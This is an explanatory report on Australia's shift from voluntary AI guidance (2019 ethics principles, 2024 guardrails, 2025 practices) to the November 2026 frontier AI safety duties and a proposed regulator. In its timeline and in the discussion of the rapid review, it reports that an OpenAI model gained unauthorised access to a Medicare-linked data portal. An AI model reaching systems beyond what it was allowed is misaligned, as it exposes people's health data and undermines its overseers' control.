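# Australia's move from voluntary AI guardrails to mandatory AI rules, 2019 to November 2026

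## What Australia announced in November 2026 and what came before

On 10 November 2026 Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that his government would impose safety and security duties on the companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and would set up a regulator to enforce those duties. Until then Australia had relied on voluntary standards and on general laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. The government had proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI in 2024 but set the proposal aside in 2025.

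The new duties would fall on all "frontier AI companies" operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government uses that term for developers of the most technologically advanced models. It announced six duties, a count that appears in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, a report for the privacy association IAPP that links to the Prime Minister's release *New Australian AI safety and security protections*, names these requirements:

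- assess the risks of their AI systems;
- disclose their safety and security frameworks, and keep doing so;
- submit their models to evaluation by third parties;
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- put additional cybersecurity safeguards in place;
- report incidents to the government.

Security controls and cybersecurity safeguards overlap, so the government's list of six may group the duties differently or include one that White leaves out.

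The regulator would have power to enforce "significant penalties", though Xinhua did not report an amount. On the same day, the government released the results of a rapid review of its arrangements for AI cyber breaches, and Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. They include considering compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions), as well as criminal penalties for egregious failures to comply. The government has therefore agreed to consider criminal penalties but has not yet decided to create them.

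### Where the law stands

The six duties are not yet legally binding. An Australian government can announce a policy on its own authority, but it needs an Act passed by both the House of Representatives and the Senate to impose new duties on companies and punish those that breach them. Albanese said that legislation would establish the regulator, so White's description of it as "newly formed" is premature.

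EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing that legislation. On 15 July 2026, Albanese had announced the Australian Standards for AI, a mandatory legal framework, and expected to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The government extended that framework to frontier AI safety in November, so early 2027 is still the best available guide. It is a weak guide because Albanese gave the date for a package centred on data centres and copyright, before the frontier duties were added, and the government could split the package into several bills.

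A parliamentary committee on AI delivered its final report in November 2026. *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, published by Dynamic Business on 24 November, still refers to a "proposed" regulator. Neither this article nor Xinhua's coverage on 10 November reported a bill before Parliament. As of early December, the duties therefore remain announced policy, and their content may change before Parliament votes.

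### From ethics principles to legal duties

| Date | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The government publishes AI ethics principles | None; voluntary |
| 2021 | The government issues its AI Action Plan | None; a policy plan |
| 2023 | The government consults the public on how to regulate AI | None; a consultation |
| September 2024 | The government publishes the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, with ten guardrails (requirements for organisations that build or use AI), and proposes making guardrails compulsory for high-risk AI | Standard voluntary; proposal never enacted |
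| December 2025 | The National AI Plan commits the government to existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute | No new duties |
| July 2026 | Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI | Legislation planned for early 2027 |
| September 2026 | The public learns that an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | None; the government commissions the rapid review |
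| 10 November 2026 | Albanese announces six duties on frontier AI companies, and a regulator | Announced policy; no date for a bill |
| November 2026 | The parliamentary committee on AI delivers its final report, with more than 40 recommendations | None; advice to the government |

In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI. This is the first recommendation in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), and it adopts the broadest option in the government's own proposals paper. The committee also wanted the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose AI models, which people can put to many uses, including ones the developer did not plan. In December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing law instead.

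The government turned back towards legislation in July 2026. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*, a law firm's briefing, treats Albanese's speech of 15 July as the fullest statement of federal AI policy up to that point. In it, Albanese invited frontier AI investors to Australia but warned that access to the Australian market would carry conditions. The speech built on the National AI Plan and on the expectations for data centres that the government had published in March 2026. Unlike those expectations, the July framework was to be law. *Australian AI Update*, from the law firm White & Case, describes the change as a reversal of the government's previous course and a sign that it had concluded AI needs "purpose-built regulation".

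Albanese committed to mandatory rules two months before the public heard of the Medicare portal breach, so the breach is a poor explanation for the decision to legislate. It may well explain why the framework grew to include the safety of frontier models. White presents the November duties as the government's response to the breach, and the timing fits, since the government commissioned its rapid review in September after OpenAI reported the intrusion. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the announcement as coming amid worldwide unease over a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

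On 12 October Parliament's committee on AI sent Albanese early advice that the government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Four weeks later Albanese announced that independent evaluation would be a legal duty. This only partly matches the committee's advice, because an outside evaluator need not work inside the company.

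### The ministers and bodies involved

Albanese leads a Labor government. Senator Tim Ayres, Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, and Andrew Charlton, Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, have handled most of its AI portfolio. The three jointly announced the July framework in *AI in Australia's interests*, which promised to attract AI investment without undercutting working conditions, dividing communities or damaging the environment.

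The Department of Industry, Science and Resources supports Ayres and Charlton and publishes the National AI Plan. Since 15 July 2026 it has shared the work with the Office of AI, a unit in the Prime Minister's department. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* gives the unit two tasks that could conflict: to design and legislate the new standards across government, and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The standards it describes concern energy and water use at large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. The framework later expanded to include the safety of frontier models, and the Office's original brief gives little indication of how its officials would approach that subject.

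The AI Safety Institute advises but does not regulate, whereas the regulator that Albanese has proposed would have its own enforcement powers. Ayres and Charlton announced the Institute in November 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, as a body to evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. Under the National AI Plan, it gives its findings to ministers and existing regulators and helps those regulators make sure that AI companies comply with Australian law, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

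The October letter and the November report both came from the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which has members from both chambers of parliament. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) records that both chambers resolved to create the committee on 20 August 2026. It can recommend legislation but cannot make it. Its membership is bipartisan, and one of its co-chairs, Senator Jonno Duniam, belongs to the opposition Liberal Party. That suggests some support for independent safety checks beyond the government's members, although endorsing a letter does not commit anyone to voting for a bill.

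### Voluntary guidance, technology-neutral law and AI-specific law

The ten guardrails of September 2024 are voluntary guidance, meaning government advice without legal force. An organisation may follow them because customers expect it, a contract requires it or the advice is good, but the government cannot punish an organisation merely for ignoring them.

Technology-neutral law applies whatever technology people use. Privacy law, for example, protects personal information whether a company keeps it in a filing cabinet or enters it into an AI model. Several ministers and agencies usually share responsibility for such law, which is why so many have been involved in Australia's AI policy. The Australian Government announced one set of AI safety priorities in a joint release whose signatories included Ayres, Charlton and Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible for competition. The priorities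 were meant to build on existing efforts to strengthen protections.

AI-specific law imposes duties on people because they develop, supply or use AI. The dedicated legislation that the Senate committee recommended in 2024 would have been AI-specific, and so would the duties announced in November 2026.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and the model scores women lower than men with the same finances. Voluntary guidance might have advised the bank to test the model for bias, but the bank could have skipped the test without penalty. Under discrimination law, a woman who was refused a loan could complain just as if a loan officer had turned her down. She would first have to suspect discrimination, though, and a model's scores are hard to see from outside. An AI-specific law could require the bank to test the model before using it, and a regulator could penalise the bank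 for skipping the test even if no applicant had yet lost a loan. Such a law can regulate the precautions that affect how likely a wrong is, whereas general law mostly responds after the wrong has happened. Unlike general law, however, it has to define terms such as "AI" or "frontier", and those definitions can go out of date.

These kinds of rule can apply side by side. A bank under a testing duty would still have to obey discrimination law, and it might follow voluntary guidance on points that neither law covers. Australia already had binding rules that applied to AI before November 2026, because privacy, consumer and discrimination law were mandatory throughout. White & Case describe a move from voluntary standards to a mandatory framework, which is accurate only for rules written specifically for AI.

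The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 has no legal force, but the Australian Standards for AI are meant to become law. Despite their names, neither is a technical standard of the kind that engineers and industry bodies agree among themselves.

### Five questions for comparing the schemes

Labels such as "voluntary" and "mandatory" hide much of what separates one scheme from another. A compulsory rule that covers three companies may change less than guidance that thousands adopt, and a strict duty that nobody checks may change nothing. Five questions bring the differences out:

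1. Whom does the scheme cover? It may apply to developers, who build a model, or to deployers, who put it to use, or to both. The November duties would fall on frontier developers, so the bank in the example would escape them unless it built such a model itself. Press accounts differ on a detail that could matter for foreign companies: Xinhua has the duties applying to companies operating in Australia, EconoTimes to companies seeking to operate there. On the second reading, compliance could become a condition of entering the market.

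2. What does it require? Some duties call for a definite act, such as reporting an incident. Others call for a level of care, such as adequate security, and leave room for argument over what is enough.

3. Who checks? A company may assess itself, hire an outside evaluator or answer to a public authority. The November plan combines independent evaluation with a regulator, but an evaluator whom the company chooses and pays has less independence than one whom the regulator appoints.

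4. What follows a breach? The answer can run from nothing at all, through bad publicity and fines, to criminal prosecution. It also depends on whether the authority can collect a fine from a company whose staff and assets are mostly abroad.

5. Who updates the rule, and how? Parliament can amend an Act, which takes time. An Act can also leave the details to a minister or regulator, who can change them faster and with less scrutiny. Xinhua's report of the announcement mentions no method for updating the six duties. The parliamentary committee had already suggested part of an answer in its October letter: a continuing parliamentary inquiry that would monitor AI and carry out rapid reviews of new regulation when needed.

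## The voluntary standards and how they were meant to work

Between 2019 and 2025 the Australian government published three sets of voluntary guidance on AI: eight ethics principles, ten guardrails and six practices. None carried penalties, so the government relied on customers, contracts, directors' duties and the prospect of binding rules to persuade organisations to follow them.

### The eight principles of 2019

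The AI Ethics Principles describe the results that good AI should produce and leave the method to whoever builds or uses it. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), AI systems should:

- benefit individuals, society and the environment;
- respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy;
- be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination;
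- protect privacy and keep data secure;
- work reliably and for their intended purpose;
- be open enough for people to know when AI is significantly affecting them;
- let people challenge a use or outcome that significantly affects them;
- have identifiable people who answer for the results.

Few companies would object to these principles, which limits their value as a check on companies. Under the fairness principle, for example, a bank's lending model should not discriminate unfairly, but the principle included no method for testing the model, no limit on the gap between men's and women's scores, and no rule about who should approve the result. The department also let the meaning of a "significant" effect depend on context. Five companies (Microsoft, National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and Flamingo AI) signed up to try the principles, as Global Government Forum reported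 in *Businesses to trial Australian government's AI principles* (2019).

### The ten guardrails of 2024

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 turned those aims into more than 100 numbered actions under ten guardrails. It covers both developers and deployers, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) concentrates on deployers, because most Australian businesses use AI that someone else built. The department left the more complex guidance for developers to a later version. An organisation that adopts the whole Standard does the following:

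1. Put someone in charge. A senior leader owns the organisation's use of AI and cannot outsource that responsibility. The organisation writes an AI strategy, works out how it will comply with the law and trains the people responsible.

2. Manage the risks. It decides how much risk it will accept, then assesses each AI system in the particular use it has in mind. It repeats the assessment when the system or the use changes.

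3. Protect systems and data. It records where data came from and what rights it has to use them, checks their quality, and applies privacy and cybersecurity rules to its AI systems.

4. Test before launch and monitor afterwards. It sets measurable pass marks, each tied to a harm it has identified, and the accountable person approves the launch only if the system meets them. It also decides whether the risk calls for regular audits, which the system's own developers should not lead.

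5. Keep people in control. A competent person answers for each system and has the authority to intervene. Staff who run or use the system get the training they need.

6. Tell people about the AI. The organisation discloses when AI helps make a decision, talks to a customer or generates content. It can choose the method, such as a label or a watermark.

7. Let people object. Anyone the system affects can raise a concern, challenge an outcome and get a response, and a named person oversees the process.

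8. Share information with suppliers and customers. Developers pass on a system's limits, test results and known risks, though they may hold back commercially sensitive details. Deployers report faults and unexpected bias back to them.

9. Keep records. The organisation maintains an inventory of its AI systems, including their purposes, data, test results and risks, so that outsiders can check its compliance.

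10. Consult the people affected. It identifies who may be better or worse off because of the system, asks about their needs, and looks for unwanted bias and barriers to access.

In one of the department's fictional examples of the guardrails in use, a vendor offers EcoRetail, a chain of 15 stores, a facial recognition system to catch shoplifters. The system is 99% accurate, so with about 300 visitors a day it could misidentify three people daily. Staff ask whether it works equally well for everyone and learn that accuracy falls to 95% for some racial groups, which is five times the error rate. The vendor also cannot explain where its database of faces came from. Nothing in the Standard forbids the purchase, but EcoRetail turns the system down because of what it learns by asking the questions under guardrails 1 and 10.

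### The six practices of 2025

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, the part of the industry department that promotes AI adoption, replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. Industry had found the Standard useful as a framework, but most who gave feedback wanted something simpler, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. The Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) has a short version for beginners, called Foundations, and a long one for specialists, called Implementation practices.

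The National AI Centre also published a table that matches the old actions to the new ones. Some of its entries refer to item numbers that the guidance does not contain, so the table is more reliable for the broad groupings than for individual actions.

| 2025 practice | Main 2024 guardrails behind it | Notable change |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | 1 (someone in charge), 5 (people in control) | Organisations document and communicate who is accountable; guardrail 1 had them publish their process |
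| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | 7 (objections), 10 (consultation) | Developers give deployers a way to escalate problems |
| Measure and manage risks | 2 (risks) | Organisations report serious incidents to regulators or the public |
| Share essential information | 6 (telling people), 8 (sharing information), 9 (records) | Record-keeping loses its own heading |
| Test and monitor | 3 (systems and data), 4 (testing) | Developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities |
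| Maintain human control | Little; most of it is new | Organisations plan how to override a system and how to retire it |

The long version covers every topic in the Standard but not all of the detail, although the National AI Centre says it incorporates every practice. Under the 2024 text, an organisation linked each pass mark to a specific harm, set a threshold and recorded why it had chosen it. The 2025 text replaces these steps with defining "clear acceptance criteria" that reflect the system's use and risks. It also drops the rule that a system's developers should not lead its audit. It does include an independent review of testing for general-purpose and higher-risk systems, but the reviewers may come from inside the same organisation.

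The short version, Foundations, is even weaker because the National AI Centre tells organisations with higher-risk uses only to "consider" getting a third party to test their systems. A small firm that reads only this version could reasonably conclude that independent testing is optional, even for software that screens job applicants.

Developers, by contrast, got more to do. The long version recommends that developers of general-purpose AI models check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, try to break its safeguards, and restrict access to its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which someone would need to copy it. Some of this work resembles what the government proposed to make compulsory in November 2026, but in 2025 all of it was voluntary.

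### What was supposed to make organisations comply

The government relied partly on the terms on which organisations buy AI. Nine of the ten guardrails came with advice on suppliers, much of it about what to put in contracts. If enough customers insisted on test results and incident reports, developers would have to provide them. Courts could also enforce a voluntary guardrail once it was written into a contract.

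This works only if the customer has bargaining power and uses it. EcoRetail could walk away because it could run its shops without facial recognition. A small company that wants a leading general-purpose model has only a handful of developers to choose from and will usually have to accept their standard terms. Many buyers also don't question their vendors' claims. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, a survey of organisations using AI, found that about two-thirds used systems from outside vendors but only 21% had assessed a vendor's performance claims. That was the least common of the 45 practices in the survey.

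Customers and the wider public were the next source of pressure. In another of the department's examples, a company called NewCo rushes out a chatbot that offers discounts only to people who say they are male. A Reddit thread about it goes viral, and thousands of customers complain. This could happen because customers were able to compare the offers they received. A rejected job applicant or borrower usually sees only their own result, and a shopper whom a camera misidentifies may not know that AI was involved. Companies also do not seem very worried about exposure. Only 14% of Fifth Quadrant's respondents were "very concerned" about damage to their reputation, though that was the highest share for any organisational risk.

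Australian law requires directors personally to act with due care and diligence. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources interprets this as requiring them to understand the risks of their organisation's AI and the laws that apply to it. A director who had followed the Standard would have useful evidence of diligence if something went wrong. But the duty concerns risks to the organisation, and harm to outsiders counts mainly when it is likely to lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business. A board could therefore study a risk carefully and decide that it was worth taking.

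The last incentive was the prospect of regulation. The department presented the Standard as a preview of possible legislation, and the first nine guardrails closely matched those it was proposing to make compulsory for high-risk AI. The department also told organisations that their records might later serve as evidence in compulsory assessments. *Responsible use of AI* (Read, Evans and colleagues, 2024), a briefing from the law firm MinterEllison, advised organisations to start aligning with the voluntary guidelines to prepare for "forthcoming regulation".

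Preparing for an Australian AI law was probably the strongest of the four incentives for a large company, because early work would save money later, but it was also the easiest for the government to remove. The 2025 guidance gives four reasons to adopt it, including customers' trust and help with navigating existing rules, and preparing for an AI law is not among them. Two months later the government decided to rely on existing law, and companies that had invested early to prepare for legislation learned that they could have waited.

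All four incentives are weakest for overseas model developers. Australians use their products heavily. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Spread the benefits* ranks Australia third in the world, adjusted for population, for consumer use of Claude, which is made by the American company Anthropic. But Australia is a small part of a global developer's market, and few Australian customers are big enough to negotiate special terms. The directors of an American company answer mainly to American company law. The government did not publish its detailed guidance for developers until October 2025, so before then a foreign laboratory that wanted to comply would have found little written for it.

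General law can reach foreign companies that deal directly with Australians. The department cites Trivago, a hotel-booking company registered in the Netherlands, which had to pay a substantial penalty after a 2022 Federal Court judgment. But Trivago had broken consumer law, whereas a foreign developer that only skipped a voluntary test would not have broken any law.

### How many organisations followed the guidance

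The best evidence of uptake is the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the research company Fifth Quadrant that the National AI Centre sponsors. For the 2025 edition, AI decision-makers at 418 organisations answered an online questionnaire in April and May. Each organisation had at least 20 employees and was using or introducing AI. About eight months after the Voluntary AI Safety Standard was released, 33% said their organisation had it in place. The AI Ethics Principles were named by 46%, and the international standard for AI management systems by 36%. Only 6% used no AI standard or guideline.

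The same survey gives reason to doubt that 33% of organisations had adopted the Standard within eight months, which would be quick for a document without legal force. Only 25% had clearly assigned responsibility for the responsible use of AI, the starting point of guardrail 1. Even if all of them were among the 33%, almost a quarter of the organisations claiming to have the Standard in place would not have taken that step. Some respondents evidently said it was "in place" without having adopted all ten guardrails.

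Fifth Quadrant also scores each organisation out of 100 on 45 practices it matched to the guardrails. The average was 43 in 2025, compared with 44 a year earlier in a survey of 413 executives (Fifth Quadrant, *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). The scoring is generous because an organisation earns two points for each practice it has introduced and one for each it only plans to introduce. A company that had introduced none of the practices but planned to introduce them all would score 50 and be categorised as "Implementing". On average, organisations with 20 to 99 employees had introduced 13 of the 45 practices, and those with 1,000 or more had introduced 16.

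The Standard may have had an effect even though the average stayed flat. Organisations new to AI scored lower (42, against 54 for those with at least four years' experience), and their growing share of the sample would have pulled the average down. The proportion in the top category, "Leading", rose by four percentage points to 12%. The first index, in 2021, classed 8% of more than 400 organisations as "mature", according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*, but the categories have since changed, so comparing the two figures is not a reliable way to measure progress.

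The National AI Centre itself reports a "saying-doing" gap. In the 2025 survey, 78% of respondents agreed with statements that their organisation's AI performed ethically, but only 29% had introduced the relevant practices. Some gap is unsurprising, since agreeing with a flattering statement is easier than introducing a practice.

Many organisations were confident in human oversight controls that they had not built, though the size of the gap depends on the comparison. Fifth Quadrant found that 58% of respondents were highly confident in their mechanisms for human control, but only 23% had introduced oversight measures designed for systems that learn or act autonomously. It reports this as a gap of 35 points. On a broader question in the same survey, which matches the confidence question more closely, 37% had some mechanism that let people intervene in critical AI decisions, a gap of 21 points.

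These figures probably make Australian business look better than it is. Respondents were describing their own work, and nobody checked their answers. The survey also left out organisations with fewer than 20 employees, which are the great majority of Australian businesses and have the least money for governance. The government does track smaller firms through the SME AI Pulse. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* describes it as a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports, for example, that more than a third of these businesses use AI, and that 40% of organisations in cities do, against 29% in the regions. But its adoption figures don't show how many of those users test their AI or keep records.

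### The case for voluntary standards and the case against

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. The government announced in January 2024 that it would write a standard, published it that September and revised it 13 months later in response to feedback, all without a vote in Parliament. An Act with the same content would have taken longer to pass and to correct, which matters because AI models change every few months.

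Voluntary guidance is also cheap, because the government needs no inspectors and companies can match their effort to the risk. A shop that uses AI to reorder stock does not need the same precautions as a bank that uses it to refuse loans. The guidance can therefore cover every organisation in the country, whereas compulsory rules would have to be narrower or impose high costs on harmless uses.

The department also based the Standard on existing international work, chiefly the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Australian exporters can therefore use much of the same paperwork at home and abroad, and foreign companies do not face separate Australian demands. Business groups liked the result. *Australia's AI blueprint to build trust and drive innovation*, from the economic think tank CEDA, praises the 2025 guidance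 as "a clear roadmap" for business.

However, aligning Australia's voluntary standards with international ones helps trade more than safety, because it adds little for developers that already follow the international standards and gives those that ignore them no new reason to comply.

The main objection to a voluntary standard is that companies can avoid the cost of testing by ignoring it. In the department's example, when NewCo follows the Standard, it finds through testing that its chatbot is biased and limits it to internal use. When NewCo ignores the Standard, it launches the chatbot within a week. The first version ends well and the second ends in scandal, but a real company might launch a biased chatbot, win customers from more cautious rivals and never get caught. A legal duty would make all of them pay for testing. The survey results fit this objection, since organisations were much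 more willing to endorse good practice than to pay for it.

They could also mean that many firms did not know how to follow the guidance. Small businesses asked for simpler instructions, and confidence in responsible AI fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. For these firms, templates and plain advice may achieve more than the threat of a fine. But the companies that build the most advanced models employ many of the world's experts in testing AI. If they skip a test, it is probably not for lack of instructions, and better guidance is unlikely to persuade them to run it.

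## The 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI

The government released its proposal for mandatory guardrails on 5 September 2024, after concluding that voluntary rules were not enough for the riskiest uses of AI.

### From consultation to proposal

The government had been consulting on AI since March 2022, according to a ministerial briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released. The main round opened in June 2023 with the discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The round received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The department reports that another 345 people joined online town halls and more than 200 attended roundtables.

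The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, a law firm's summary, concludes that existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI and that the government would seek to regulate instead of relying only on companies' promises. The government itself undertook only to "consider mandatory safeguards" for those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, and left open whether to amend existing laws or take another route. iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* reported that the safeguards might include "possible forms of certification", an idea included in the September proposal as the tenth guardrail.

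A temporary AI Expert Group then helped turn the commitment into a proposal. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), an announcement from ADM+S, a research centre with three professors in the group, says the experts led the work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says instead that officials developed the guardrails in consultation with the experts.

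Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched the proposal and the Standard together. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) told businesses that the Standard would give them certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". He spoke as if compulsory rules were certain to follow, but the government had committed only to a four-week consultation on options.

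The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the proposal in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which has the same title as the 2023 discussion paper. The department argued that many existing laws assume a person makes each decision, and that most apply to the business using AI rather than the company that built it. Regulators could not see how developers had trained their models, and people harmed by a model often could not prove it. Manufacturers of medicines and medical devices already had to meet safety requirements before sale, and the department wanted a similar preventive approach for high-risk AI. This approach would not cover uses such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather.

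### Judging a use by the harm it could do

An AI system could become high-risk in two ways, and the usual one depended on what people would use it for. Organisations would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations, where nothing justifies the harm;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar importance to them;
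- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

They would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. This step decides most classifications, since almost any software could harm somebody slightly. The department suggested considering who would be harmed, the number of people affected, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and how well any safeguards worked.

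The department classed automated CV scanning as high-risk where the software determines whether a person is suitable for a job, because of the harm it could cause. Software that rejects all but 200 of 10,000 applications, for example, might mark women down, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool did, and so threaten a right that discrimination law protects. It also decides who has a chance of a job, which is significant enough to be treated like a legal effect. A bias against women or an ethnic minority would harm them as a group as well as individually. The harm is severe and widespread because the software repeats the same mistake across thousands of applications and the people it rejects cannot see why they were rejected.

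The department thought a system that fills in payroll forms from attendance records was unlikely to be high-risk. Automated rostering could be high-risk if, for example, it was likely to schedule shifts without regard to employees' caring duties and so make it harder for them to work.

Whether facial recognition counted as high-risk also depended on its use. Unlocking a phone would not count, but a shop's use of cameras to identify thieves raised questions of privacy and discrimination. EcoRetail, the fictional chain of shops, had to ask its vendor how accurate such a system was for different racial groups. If the law had treated the system as high-risk, the vendor would have had to test that accuracy even if no customer asked.

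The proposal's weak point was that organisations would classify their own systems and could count their safeguards when judging the risk. An employer could decide that bias testing had made its CV scanner low-risk, then argue that it no longer had to test. Judging the risk before counting any safeguards would have avoided this.

The department also asked whether to replace or supplement the principles with a list of high-risk uses, as the European Union had done and Canada had proposed. A list makes it easy for a recruitment company to check whether it is covered, but it can also capture harmless tools, such as scheduling software that falls under "employment", and it has to be updated as new uses appear. The EU exempts harmless uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, and the department was open to copying these exemptions. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately, and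 asked whether Australia should ban some uses outright.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models could also count as high-risk, regardless of how they were used. The department's definition included models that people could adapt for a variety of purposes or build into other systems. The danger of an unplanned use may become clear too late to prevent the harm.

Under the proposal, a company that sold online access to a large language model, which generates text, would be subject to the guardrails because of the model's range of abilities. Nobody would have to show that any customer's use was high-risk, whether the customer was writing advertisements, summarising medical notes or composing scam messages. The developer would have to attack its own model in tests to find dangerous abilities, deal with built-in problems such as bias and security flaws, and address the risks of its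 customers' foreseeable uses. If it was training one of the most advanced models, in which potentially dangerous abilities might emerge, it would also have to disclose the training run to the government. A customer that used the model to screen job applicants would have duties of its own, because that use is high-risk under the principles.

The proposal was inconsistent about which models the guardrails would cover. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced the category as "advanced, highly-capable" models, but a few pages later proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. That broader group would include a small language model that a university gives away for others to adapt, even though it may have none of the abilities that worried the department.

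The department asked for views on narrowing the category. One option it suggested was a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations used to train a model. This is fairly easy to apply, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is, and developers who train more efficiently can build a capable model below it. The glossary also wrongly defined the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed rather than the total operations used in training. The department's other suggestions included advice from a scientific panel.

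Canada's draft law applied guardrails to every general-purpose model. The EU applied a basic set to all of them and added requirements for those that posed "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a very large scale. The EU's approach would have suited the department's reasoning better, because it lets a regulator impose far fewer requirements on the university than on the leading developers.

### Conformity assessment in place of consultation

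The proposed mandatory guardrails would bind only organisations developing or deploying high-risk AI, whereas organisations could apply the voluntary Standard at any level of risk (Newcomb, Horder and colleagues, 2024, *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*).

Only the tenth guardrail differed substantially between the Standard and the proposal. The Standard called for organisations to consult the people their AI affected, while the proposal required a conformity assessment, which checks that an organisation has met its legal obligations before a high-risk system goes on the market. The assessor would work mainly from the technical records required by guardrail 9 and the accountability process required by guardrail 1. A developer that passed would receive a certificate it could show to customers and the public, and would have to repeat the assessment periodically.

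The department left open whether the developer, an outside firm, a government body or a regulator would carry out the assessment. The answer might change over time because Australia could lack enough qualified assessors at first. The choice would largely determine how reliable the certificate was. If the maker of the CV scanner assessed its own product, an employer would have little more than the maker's word that it was fair. An outside assessor might catch a test that left out older applicants, but it would charge for the work and could delay the launch.

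The department was also unclear about whether a customer that changed a system needed a new assessment. It wrote in its description of guardrail 10 that an organisation "will be required" to get one after retraining a system, but in its table of duties that a new assessment "may be required". An employer that retrained the CV scanner on its own past hiring decisions could easily introduce a new bias, and would not know from the proposal whether it had to pay for another assessment.

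The department called open engagement with affected people critical and wanted their representatives to help assess risks, but it gave consultation no numbered guardrail of its own. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney asked the government to add one, according to UTS (2024). It also wanted a duty covering the retirement of AI systems. A regulator can check for a certificate more easily than it can judge whether a company listened to people, but the people a system affects may notice problems that an assessor working from the developer's records would miss.

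### How developers and deployers would share the duties

The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever had the information and control needed to carry it out. For example, the maker of the CV scanner knows what data it used for training, while only the employer can tell applicants that software will read their applications.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manages risks in the model and those it can foresee | Manages the risks of its own use and watches for new ones |
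| Data | Checks, tracks and secures training and test data | Does the same for any data it adds |
| Testing | Tests the system, then improves it using feedback | Monitors the system in use |
| Human control | Builds in ways for people to understand and stop the system | Trains the people who oversee it |
| Disclosure | Makes it possible to label AI content, where feasible | Tells people about AI decisions and conversations, and labels content |
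| Complaints | No specific duty | Sets up a way for people to complain |
| Sharing information | Explains the system's abilities, limits and risks | Reports incidents and new risks to the developer |
| Conformity assessment | Completes one before deployment | May need a new one after changing the system |

Deployers would report incidents to the developer, whereas the duties announced in November 2026 include reporting to the government. People who only used or encountered a system would have no new duties.

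The proposal did not clearly separate the two roles. The department defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. On a literal reading, an employer that adjusted the CV scanner to suit its own vacancies would become a developer and take on the heavier duties. The EU treats a business as the developer if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The department asked whether Australia needed a similar rule. It also asked what the developer of an open-source model should have to do, since anyone can change such a model after its release.

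The proposal set no penalties. The department left enforcement and liability to depend on which kind of law the government chose.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The first option was to amend existing laws one by one. Each department would look for gaps in the laws it managed and add the missing guardrails. Businesses and regulators already knew these laws, and a company working in one sector would face little duplication. The government could also learn as it went, and could set different rules for AI in hospitals than for AI in banks.

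But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that under this option, existing regulators could require checks before sale only where their laws already allowed it, as the law on medical products does. A hospital's diagnostic software could therefore be checked before sale while the CV scanner was not. Different regulators might define high-risk AI differently, and some might lack the staff or interest to act at all. The department also expected this option to take longer to cover the whole economy than a single reform would, and to burden companies that worked in several sectors.

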